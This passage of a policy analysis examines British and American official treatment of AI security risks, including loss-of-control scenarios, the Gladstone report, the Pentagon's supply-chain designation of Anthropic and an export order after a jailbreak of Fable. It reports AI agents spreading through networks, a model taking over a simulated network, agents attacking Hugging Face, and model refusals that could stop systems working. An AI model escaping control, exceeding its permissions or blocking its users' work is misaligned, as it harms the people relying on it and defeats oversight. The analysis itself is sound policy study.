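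But the register already includes such guesses. Officials put the chance of "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" at 1–5%, even though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They also added digital resilience failure after a single global outage, in July 2024, and published it with a likelihood range of 1% to above 25%. However, experts on nuclear weapons can study decades of false alarms and near misses, while comparable records for AI agents barely exist. The near-miss reporting that the government was considering in October could begin to supply them, but only if it covers developers, because victims cannot report an agent that a company stopped before it reached anyone else's computers.

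A second difficulty is that experts disagree on how loss of control would happen. A system might have learned the wrong goal in training, follow a careless instruction too literally, or become too useful to switch off. The pandemic entry already deals with a similar uncertainty. It now allows for "disease X", an unidentified pathogen, and its scenario specifies how many people fall ill without specifying the cause. Officials could likewise write an AI scenario that specifies the harm and leaves the cause open.

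The analogy with disease X is limited. Any such disease would fill hospital beds, but an AI system out of control might corrupt financial records, shut down a port or do something no one has thought of, and each would need a different response. Officials would have to choose one scenario, which is difficult. An agent opening a few files would be too trivial for a national register. Human extinction would fail the rule that excludes highly unlikely variations or, if it passed, make the other risks in the register look unimportant. In an intermediate scenario, agents from one developer might spread through the computers of several British organisations for a week while the developer struggles to identify and stop them. The events of 2026 make this plausible, though still unusual.

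Officials would probably find the duplication objection most persuasive, because they already plan for consequences rather than causes. A water company that loses control of its pumps needs tankers and bottled water whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent. The new cyber and outage entries already cover most of the physical results, and another entry would give planners more paperwork but no more emergency supplies.

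But stopping a runaway agent would be different from dealing with a criminal attack, where the police look for people. Officials would first need to reach the developer, which may well be American, and find out whether it can recognise its own agents' activity. Narayan acknowledged in October that other countries develop much of the technology on which Britain depends. Officials would also need to know who has the authority to demand a shutdown, and what to do if copies are running on machines that the developer does not control. A plan for ransomware does not settle these questions, which would be better settled before an emergency.

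The scoring rules would also cause problems. An attack that nobody told an AI agent to carry out would presumably count as an accident, so officials would have to estimate the agent's behaviour over five years, although AI models' abilities change within months. The two-year period used for malicious risks would suit this risk better, regardless of the agent's intent.

On balance, there is a good case for including a modest loss-of-control scenario, mainly because an entry would bring a lead department, a published description and a reason to hold an exercise. The score would be the least valuable part. The case is much weaker for the catastrophic version, where a score would add false precision to a dispute that research has not resolved. The gradual version belongs in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* rather than in a register of sudden emergencies. Even a paragraph in that analysis would require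 every department that owns a risk to consider it at the next update.

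## American intelligence assessments and the Gladstone report

American intelligence agencies have written much less than British officials about whether AI could escape human control. Their agreed public view appears in the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes. It concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", while British officials assess accidents over five years. An American analyst who expected trouble from AI in 2030 would therefore have less reason to mention it than a British one.

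*Defense in Depth*, a far more alarming report, came out on 11 March 2024, the same day as that year's threat assessment. Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, wrote it under contract to the State Department, so the firm's conclusions were easy to mistake for the government's own.

### Four editions of the threat assessment

American intelligence agencies finished their 2023 Annual Threat Assessment in early February, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The assessment grouped AI with biotechnology as fields spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms or prevent dangerous outcomes. Among rivals, it associated AI mainly with China, which was expanding its use of AI and data analysis for surveillance.

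The U.S. Intelligence Community's next edition (2024) is dated 5 February, and ODNI (2024) released it five weeks later. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares that edition with the two that followed. In 2024, analysts described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and raised the possibility of new chemical weapons and of materials that could make the Chinese or Russian armed forces more competitive. They also expected governments to use generative AI for "transnational repression", meaning the pursuit of critics who live abroad.

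According to CDO Magazine, the same edition warned of unintended consequences such as widespread deepfakes and AI-generated viruses. These consequences are unintended only from the developer's point of view, since deepfakes and viruses do harm mostly because somebody chooses to make and spread them.

A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) sorted all threats "by actor or perpetrator", starting with drug cartels and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI had no heading of its own and appeared in the chapters on China and Russia as something those states used. ODNI wrote that the Chinese armed forces probably planned to use large language models to create fake news and imitate people. In 2024, pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors to divide Americans over immigration, drugs and abortion. Russia was using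 AI in anti-drone equipment and to make deepfakes. ODNI wrote that Russia wanted the deepfakes to spread misinformation, influence foreign politics and "stoke further fear", though Defense One wrongly complained that ODNI had not described their purpose.

Harm that nobody intends is hard to place when threats are sorted by perpetrator. Even the research accident that may have started the Covid-19 pandemic appeared in the chapter on China. The chapters on China and Russia contained nothing about AI accidents or loss of control.

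In its March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own heading, in a chapter on technological challenges that came before the chapters on military, space and cyber threats. It called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". The only rival it named in this passage was China, "the most capable competitor", which wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also wrote that AI and quantum computing "open up new risks", and that it was essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". It added that military and intelligence uses of AI required careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment.

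| Edition | Place of AI | Rivals linked to AI | Main treatment of AI | Accidents or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Beside biotechnology | Mainly China | A fast-spreading technology that rivals exploit | General concern about dangerous outcomes |
| 2024 | Among new technologies | China, Russia | A tool for armies and repressive governments | "Unintended consequences", mostly involving misuse |
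| 2025 | Under individual states | China, Russia | A tool of those states | None in the chapters on China and Russia |
| 2026 | Its own heading | China | A field of competition, a military tool and a source of new risks | Humans must keep control; "risk of AI autonomy" |

The new sentences in the 2026 edition are short and rather odd. The sentence about keeping control gives advice, which intelligence analysts normally leave to policymakers. The sentence about autonomy follows a list of uses of AI such as choosing targets, steering uncrewed vehicles and sorting intelligence. The United States also uses AI for all of these, so the warning covers American machines as well as foreign ones. The AI passage describes no incident in which people lost control, and it omits terms such as "probably" and "almost certainly", which analysts use elsewhere in the assessment.

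Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, used stronger language when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In her written statement, Gabbard (2026) said that people had to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She came close to treating the machines themselves as hostile actors, since she described them as acting without direction from a foreign state. She also said that widespread adoption of AI would pose risks even if China overtook the United States.

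Her main example, however, was a case of ordinary misuse in August 2025, when "cyber actors" used an AI tool to steal data from governments, health services and religious institutions and extort money from them. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but her written statement does not name a country.

The 2026 edition surprisingly leaves AI out of its chapters on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction. Gabbard told senators that AI would probably speed up cyber threats. The weapons chapter warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to "novel biological threats", and the Department of Homeland Security had reported on AI's connection to such threats in 2024. On these subjects, the assessment's AI passage notes only that AI could affect cyber operations and help design weapons.

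Defense One's headline, in which the agencies "elevate" AI to "a top global threat", is therefore an overstatement. The analysts listed organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction as their top concerns for the American homeland, but not AI. The article is more accurate than its headline, because it describes AI as a force that shapes other threats. It also notes that AI-generated disinformation was a prominent subject at the 2024 hearing but had almost disappeared as a subject by 2026.

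### The memorandum of 2024 and the plan of 2025

Unlike the threat assessments, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, told agencies what to do. It made the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, the government's main contact with companies for testing frontier models. The institute had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two such models before their public release.

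Biden told the testers to check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. They also had to check whether it could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. These last two tests came much closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the 2025 threat assessment, which ODNI published five months later. The testers would examine the model itself, regardless of who might use it, rather than start from a hostile state as the intelligence analysts did.

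The memorandum required the NSA to run classified tests of models' ability to assist cyber attacks, and the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. It also had a classified annex. Companies took part voluntarily, so developers did not have to hand over their models.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed mainly to win a technological race against China by removing regulation and building data centres, but it kept the idea of government testing. It asked the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to examine Chinese models. The plan said that the most powerful systems might pose "novel national security risks" in cyber attack and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also called for tighter enforcement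 of export controls on advanced chips and for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

The plan's list of dangers did not include models that behave maliciously on their own. It still addressed control, but mainly as a subject for research. It acknowledged that developers poorly understood how their models work and proposed a programme to study how to interpret and control them. It also instructed the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation from its AI risk guidance. By the following March, disinformation had nearly disappeared from the threat assessment. The intelligence agencies' emphasis had thus moved in the same direction as the administration's policy, though this doesn't prove that anyone told the analysts what to write.

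These documents differ in legal force. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of the measures that had followed from it. The revocation did not itself cancel the memorandum. The Action Plan recommends policies, which need separate orders, budgets or laws to take effect. Voluntary testing continued under Trump, with a new name and a narrower list of dangers. Until the government restricted particular models in 2026, it needed the companies' consent to test frontier systems. The annual threat assessment is required by law, so ending it would take an act of Congress.

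### What Gladstone proposed

The State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* in late 2022, around when ChatGPT was released. The department paid $250,000 for it, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm, founded the year before, that wrote reports and briefed officials on AI safety.

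Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote in *Defense in Depth* that they had worked for thirteen months and spoken with more than 200 people. These included officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud computing companies and AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. VentureBeat reported that some of the contacts at the AI companies were executives.

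The Gladstone report identified two catastrophic dangers. The first was weaponisation. The report warned that security at the leading companies was too weak, and that someone could steal an advanced model and use it against the United States. It compared some of the resulting risks to weapons of mass destruction. The second was loss of control, which it defined as a future system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This definition is much stricter than people being unable to stop a system readily, and none of the incidents of 2026 came close to meeting it.

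The Gladstone report argued that competition between companies made both dangers worse by rewarding speed over safety. It argued that the spread of advanced models also made them worse, because each additional developer created another opportunity for theft or error.

The Gladstone report proposed a sequence of increasingly strong controls. The government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. It would also set up an observatory to follow the technology and prepare plans for emergencies. Congress would then establish a system of civil and criminal liability and create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and license developers. Eventually an international agency would check that countries were complying.

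Harris and colleagues based the strictness of the controls on a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the best available. Nuclear experts use a similar measure for how quickly a country could produce material for a bomb. In the plan's example, regulators aim for a timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They estimate how fast a determined group could build one under worst-case assumptions. If the estimate is less than 18 months, they tighten the controls so that the government has enough warning to respond.

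The report also recommended regulating the computing power used to train AI models, according to CDO Magazine. Time magazine, which broke the story, reported that under the proposal Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain level of computing power. The new agency would choose the level, and the report suggested, as an example, setting it just above what had been needed to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

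Both examples were soon out of date. By 2026, anyone could download open-weight models far more capable than GPT-4, so an 18-month barrier to building its equivalent would have protected nothing. The Gladstone report allowed for this by recommending that regulators update their thresholds, but an agency that has to consult, write rules and defend them in court would find it difficult to do so often. A limit on training also does little about models that have already been released.

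The Gladstone report acknowledged that some of its measures were "unprecedented," that some of its recommendations might be flawed and needed checking by specialists, and that too much regulation could harm innovation. Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on large training runs. Congress did not enact the ban or create the licensing agency.

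### The evidence behind the warning

David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet, "Certainly there's a lot of hype," but he also saw "a lot of real-world threats".

The 13-page executive summary is a weak basis for such strong claims. It lists fourteen sources. Two are sections of an earlier report by Harris and colleagues, one is a theoretical research paper, and the other eleven are statements by AI companies and their leaders, or news articles about them. To support the comparison with weapons of mass destruction, Harris and colleagues cite their earlier report, the research paper, testimony by Anthropic's chief executive and a social media post about malware by one of the company's founders. These sources are evidence that people in the industry were worried, or said they were, but not of how likely a catastrophe was.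 The British government had warned a few months earlier that commercial incentives were likely to influence what such people said.

The full report is much longer and draws on the conversations, but these have a similar weakness. GZERO Media writes that Gladstone asked people what risks "keep them up at night", which is a good way to collect possible dangers but doesn't reliably measure how many experts take each one seriously. The number of people consulted shows how widely Gladstone asked, but they were not a representative sample. Still, employees may say things in private that their companies would not publish, and an outsider could hardly have learned about poor security at these companies any other way.

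CNN reported that, according to the full text, some employees of the leading companies privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The report cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year. This should make readers a little more sceptical of the 20% estimate, but it is weak evidence against the lower ones, because an event with a 4% chance usually doesn't happen.

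### How a contractor's opinion became a government warning

*Defense in Depth* states on its first page that its authors' views "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the United States government. The Department had commissioned the report and would review it, but that did not mean it agreed with the report, since governments often reject advice they have paid outsiders to give.

Most news reports correctly said that the government had commissioned the report, but they put this where readers would give it too much weight. Time's headline attributed the warning to a "government-commissioned report". WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* connected the report with the administration as a whole. CDO Magazine called it a "us-govt-authorized-report" in the link to its article, though no one had authorised the conclusions. Gladstone's supporters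 could encourage the same impression with accurate words. A description reprinted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* calls the report the "first-ever assessment" of its kind commissioned by the State Department, and in Washington "assessment" usually means a judgement by government analysts.

Articles also described the danger differently. The phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species" comes from the full report. A footnote in the executive summary is milder, defining catastrophic risks as "up to and including" events that would lead to extinction. WORLD presented the extinction phrase as the worst case, while TheStreet wrote that AI "could" pose such a threat if it remained unregulated. Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024) omitted these conditions and stated that AI poses "a clear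 danger" of triggering such a threat.

The intelligence agencies' own assessment, released on the same day as the Gladstone report, contained no comparable warning about extinction. It was a better guide than the Gladstone report to what the American government thought of AI in March 2024.

### What the agencies believe

In September 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein examined this difference in "Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?" He argued that the intelligence agencies see AI only as magnifying existing threats. In 2023 British officials had reached a similar but more qualified judgement about generative AI.

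The 2025 edition strongly supports his view. In it, China and Russia have the same goals as before, and AI helps them reach those goals faster. Most of the 2026 edition also fits his view, as does Gabbard's statement about cyber attacks.

But "only" is too strong. The 2026 analysts wrote of "new risks" and of the "risk of AI autonomy", and neither phrase describes a known adversary using better tools. Gabbard's remark about machines that act against Americans' interests fits his claim even less well. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's professional journal, raises another danger that requires no adversary. Intelligence agencies might come to depend on tools that their designers cannot fully explain. The article is sceptical of both "doomsayers" and enthusiasts. It does not commit the agency to its views, but it shows that intelligence professionals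 were discussing failures of AI as well as its use by enemies.

Klippenstein could more easily defend the claim that the agencies have published almost no analysis of any other danger. A few sentences with no example, likelihood or date are not enough to show that loss of control was a settled concern.

Defenders of the agencies can reply that public versions leave out classified concerns. The foreword to the 2026 assessment ends by offering policymakers more information "in a classified setting", but the 2025 edition makes the same offer in almost identical words, so the sentence is routine and isn't evidence of classified concerns about AI in particular.

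Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, makes a better general case in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, a reply to critics who thought the 2026 edition understated cyber threats. He argues that the agencies base their public judgements on large amounts of secret material and privately brief organisations that need the details. The same could be true of AI, since the 2024 memorandum ordered classified tests and had a secret annex. The agencies probably know more about dangerous models than they publish.

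The agencies' secret view is not necessarily more alarming. Classified test results could show that a model is less useful to an attacker than its developer claims, and secret reporting on AI may mostly concern Chinese chips and weapons. The agencies have also published frightening judgements while protecting their sources. In the same 2026 edition, they predicted that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. If they had a firm judgement that AI might escape control, they could have stated it in equally general terms. The missile forecast also shows that they look well beyond the next year when they consider a danger serious enough.

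A simpler explanation for the thin coverage is that the agencies exist mainly to watch foreigners. American companies build many of the most capable models, and a fault in one is not a foreign threat unless another country steals the model or exploits the fault. Gabbard's remark suggests that the division between foreign and domestic threats was becoming harder to maintain.

In September, Klippenstein was judging the agencies largely by the 2026 edition, a six-month-old text that used information available up to 14 March. That was before AISI reported the first complete takeover of its simulated network and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The NSA had also joined its Five Eyes partners in June in warning that frontier models would transform cyber attack within months. The next annual assessment will be a better test of his claim, particularly if the analysts discuss the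 Hugging Face attack and decide whether to list it under a country, a company or the machines themselves.

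## American decisions of 2026 about particular models and companies

The annual threat assessments treat AI mostly as a technology that rivals might exploit. In 2026 the Trump administration also made security judgements about the American company Anthropic and two of its models. Such exceptional measures had not followed Sunak's warnings in 2023. Because the judgements had legal consequences, officials had to name the powers they were using and, once Anthropic sued, give their reasons in court.

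| Decision | Who made it, and under what power | Threat alleged | Evidence published | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products, 27 February | President Trump, in a social media post that cited no statute | The company was endangering troops and national security | None in the post | A California court found it unlawful in August |
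| Anthropic is a "supply chain risk", 3 March | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Sabotage or hidden control of military AI | A four-page memo, which emerged in court | The same court struck it down |
| The same label under a second law, 3 March | Hegseth, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Claude might not work when the military needed it | Past refusals by Claude and a dispute over a military operation | In force, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
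| Foreign nationals need a licence to use Fable and Mythos, 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under export control law | Use by foreign military intelligence | None in the letter | Lifted on 30 June |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Until early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), no other company's AI could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

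In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the Pentagon could not do without a company the first would label too dangerous to use.

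Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Quartz (2026) reports that the Pentagon had never before given an American company this label.

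The first of the two laws Hegseth used arose from concerns in 2010 about foreign components in military computers. Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The law allowed the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from such systems, but not to stop contractors from dealing with that supplier elsewhere.

The government's entire written case under this law was a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, dated three days after the two posts. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users ask. The government did not rebut this and later dropped the backdoor argument.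 It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Officials weakened their case further by seeking closer cooperation with Anthropic while treating it as a suspected saboteur. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, and news reports in the court record describe the NSA starting to use it.

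Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That statement helped Anthropic a great deal in court. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied the law. The judge wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. The Pentagon still did not have to buy Claude, and the same judge had already said in a preliminary injunction in March that it could switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

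The government did better under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge its designation under that law separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

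On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage" at a critical moment. The majority cited some restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it performing tasks for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation overseas. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions.

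The majority's concern is serious, because a weapon that refuses to work fails its user whatever its maker intended. But the evidence that Claude would refuse to work was thin. The government's favourite example in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security work. Anthropic had since fixed the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim about altering Claude after delivery.

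That reasoning could apply to almost any company that trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. In the British terms, a supplier without hostile intent is a risk but not a threat. The appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic without showing that the company had hostile intent.

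The two courts were interpreting different laws, so both could be right about what a supply chain risk is, but they disagree more directly about motive. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Michael's memo supports both readings. Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is hard to explain except as punishment, but the narrower exclusion at least addresses a worry about military systems.

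In June Trump said that he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat, but his remark did not change the designation, which government lawyers defended in another brief in July. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

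### The order on Fable and Mythos

The June order was separate from the Pentagon dispute and came from a different department. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but has extra safeguards against helping with cyber attacks. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Amodei, and that night Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

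Reporters from Reuters and Bloomberg saw copies of the letter, so there is little doubt about what it required. Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the two powers Lutnick cited:

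- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second power explains why press accounts of the letter differ. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick acted because officials feared that foreign military intelligence might use the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times) reports that he "gave no basis" for the restrictions. Lutnick had invoked a rule that applies only where such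 a risk exists, but he apparently offered no facts to show that it did.

Anthropic believed officials had acted because they learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable to look for software flaws. According to the company, the method had found only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find. Mondaq cites public reports that another American company had raised the alarm, and that the jailbreak gave access to much more serious abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem and said it had damaged the government's trust. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its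 release. If this is true, officials changed their minds within three days.

No public test shows how much capability the jailbreak unlocked. The concern was reasonable in principle, since an earlier Mythos model had taken over AISI's simulated company network that spring. But restricting access by nationality was a strange response, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese spy. It was also impractical, since Anthropic could not identify foreign users at short notice and American customers lost access to the models too.

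The legal basis was also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that AI companies generally do not export their models. The models stay on the companies' computers while customers use them remotely, and the export regulations do not cover remote access. One expert said the department had never used the 2018 power before.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later, after a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days, and its legality is still in doubt.

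It may still have affected other companies. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, the administration had issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with developers over the release of frontier models. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners. The company's compliance was formally voluntary, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for two weeks is likely to find such a request hard to refuse.

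### Senator Warner's claim

On 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly described what the NSA had told him about Mythos and classified systems. His statement is a second-hand account of a briefing, which is much weaker evidence than a published test. However, his position gives him access to secret briefings, and reports that the NSA was using Mythos make it plausible that the agency had tested it.

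Any claim that a model can defeat classified systems warrants caution. The government usually keeps such systems separate from the internet, so an attacker would first have to get the model, or a connection to it, inside. As with AISI's ranges, how much a test shows also depends on whether the model started inside the network and whether anyone was defending the network. The timing does not show that the briefing led to the export order either. Lutnick justified the order by citing the danger of foreign military intelligence using the models.

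### Theft and distillation

An order like Lutnick's can only control people who use a model through its developer. It has no effect on a government or company that has its own copy, which is one reason officials consider copying a security threat.

The most complete way to copy a model is to steal its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The thief can then run the model on private computers, remove its safeguards and use it without the developer knowing. A less direct method is distillation, in which a company sends a model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The new model is usually less capable than the original, but distillation costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. It doesn't require breaking into anything, and developers often use it on their own models to make cheaper versions.

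On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. In its title, as given in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), the agencies accuse "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies" of "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" against American companies. The charge is more specific than those in the annual assessments.

The security argument against distillation is that it undermines other American policies. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are meant to make frontier models harder to build there, and distillation saves developers some of that effort. A distilled model may also gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. However, there is no public evidence that the Chinese models used in many of the ARTEX attacks got their hacking skills from distillation.

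The alleged victims also have an obvious commercial interest in fewer cheap competitors, and they hold most of the records that could show who copied what. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may break the developer's terms of service, but it is quite different from breaking in and stealing the weights. Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own research. China has rejected similar accusations, including Anthropic's about the espionage campaign of 2025.

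On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic faced significant risks from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers. According to a Reuters summary in the Daily Sabah, two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the leading laboratories were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the scale to rate how well companies protect their model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attacks by capable states.

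If the report is correct, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal a frontier model. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately commented. The report is consistent with what employees had told Gladstone more than two years earlier. However, the rating describes the companies' defences and does not show that anyone has stolen a model.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

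On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic was one of the signatories. Four days earlier, the appeals court had upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work as a security risk.

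Trump then created a Super Intelligence (SI) Force to oversee AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that he put Clayton, who had by then taken over Gabbard's post, in charge of it. The Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. Its tasks include drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

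Clayton described those threats in a television interview the day after the Force's first meeting in October, naming two main ones, according to Timothy Frudd in The Epoch Times. The first was espionage against American AI companies by foreign states or commercial rivals. Clayton mentioned China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical ability. The second was cyber attack on digital infrastructure, including water, electricity and defence. He said that AI "amplifies" this risk, which is close to the British judgement of 2023.

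Clayton's example of espionage was the arrest of an OpenAI software engineer, a Saudi national accused of hiding a recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings. He said the case showed how far people would go to overtake the United States or keep up with it. The case was weak support for that conclusion, because the allegation was unproven and Frudd's account of the charges does not connect the engineer with any government. There was better evidence that foreign states were misusing American AI. In September Anthropic reported that the Iranian regime had used its models to track US Navy ships, and that a Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to help recruit spies. Both cases involved the use of Anthropic's product rather than its theft.

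In March, Gabbard warned about machines acting on their own. The reports of Clayton's interview contain no similar warning, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face since then. The Force may still consider the subject. At its first meeting, it asked the President's science and technology advisers to study the risks of AI and began planning how to carry out the accord.

The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force, which was to work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. This list suits prosecutors, who need someone to charge, but it omits accidents and AI agents that misbehave, which the companies' internal controls would have to catch.

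## China's official account of AI as a security risk

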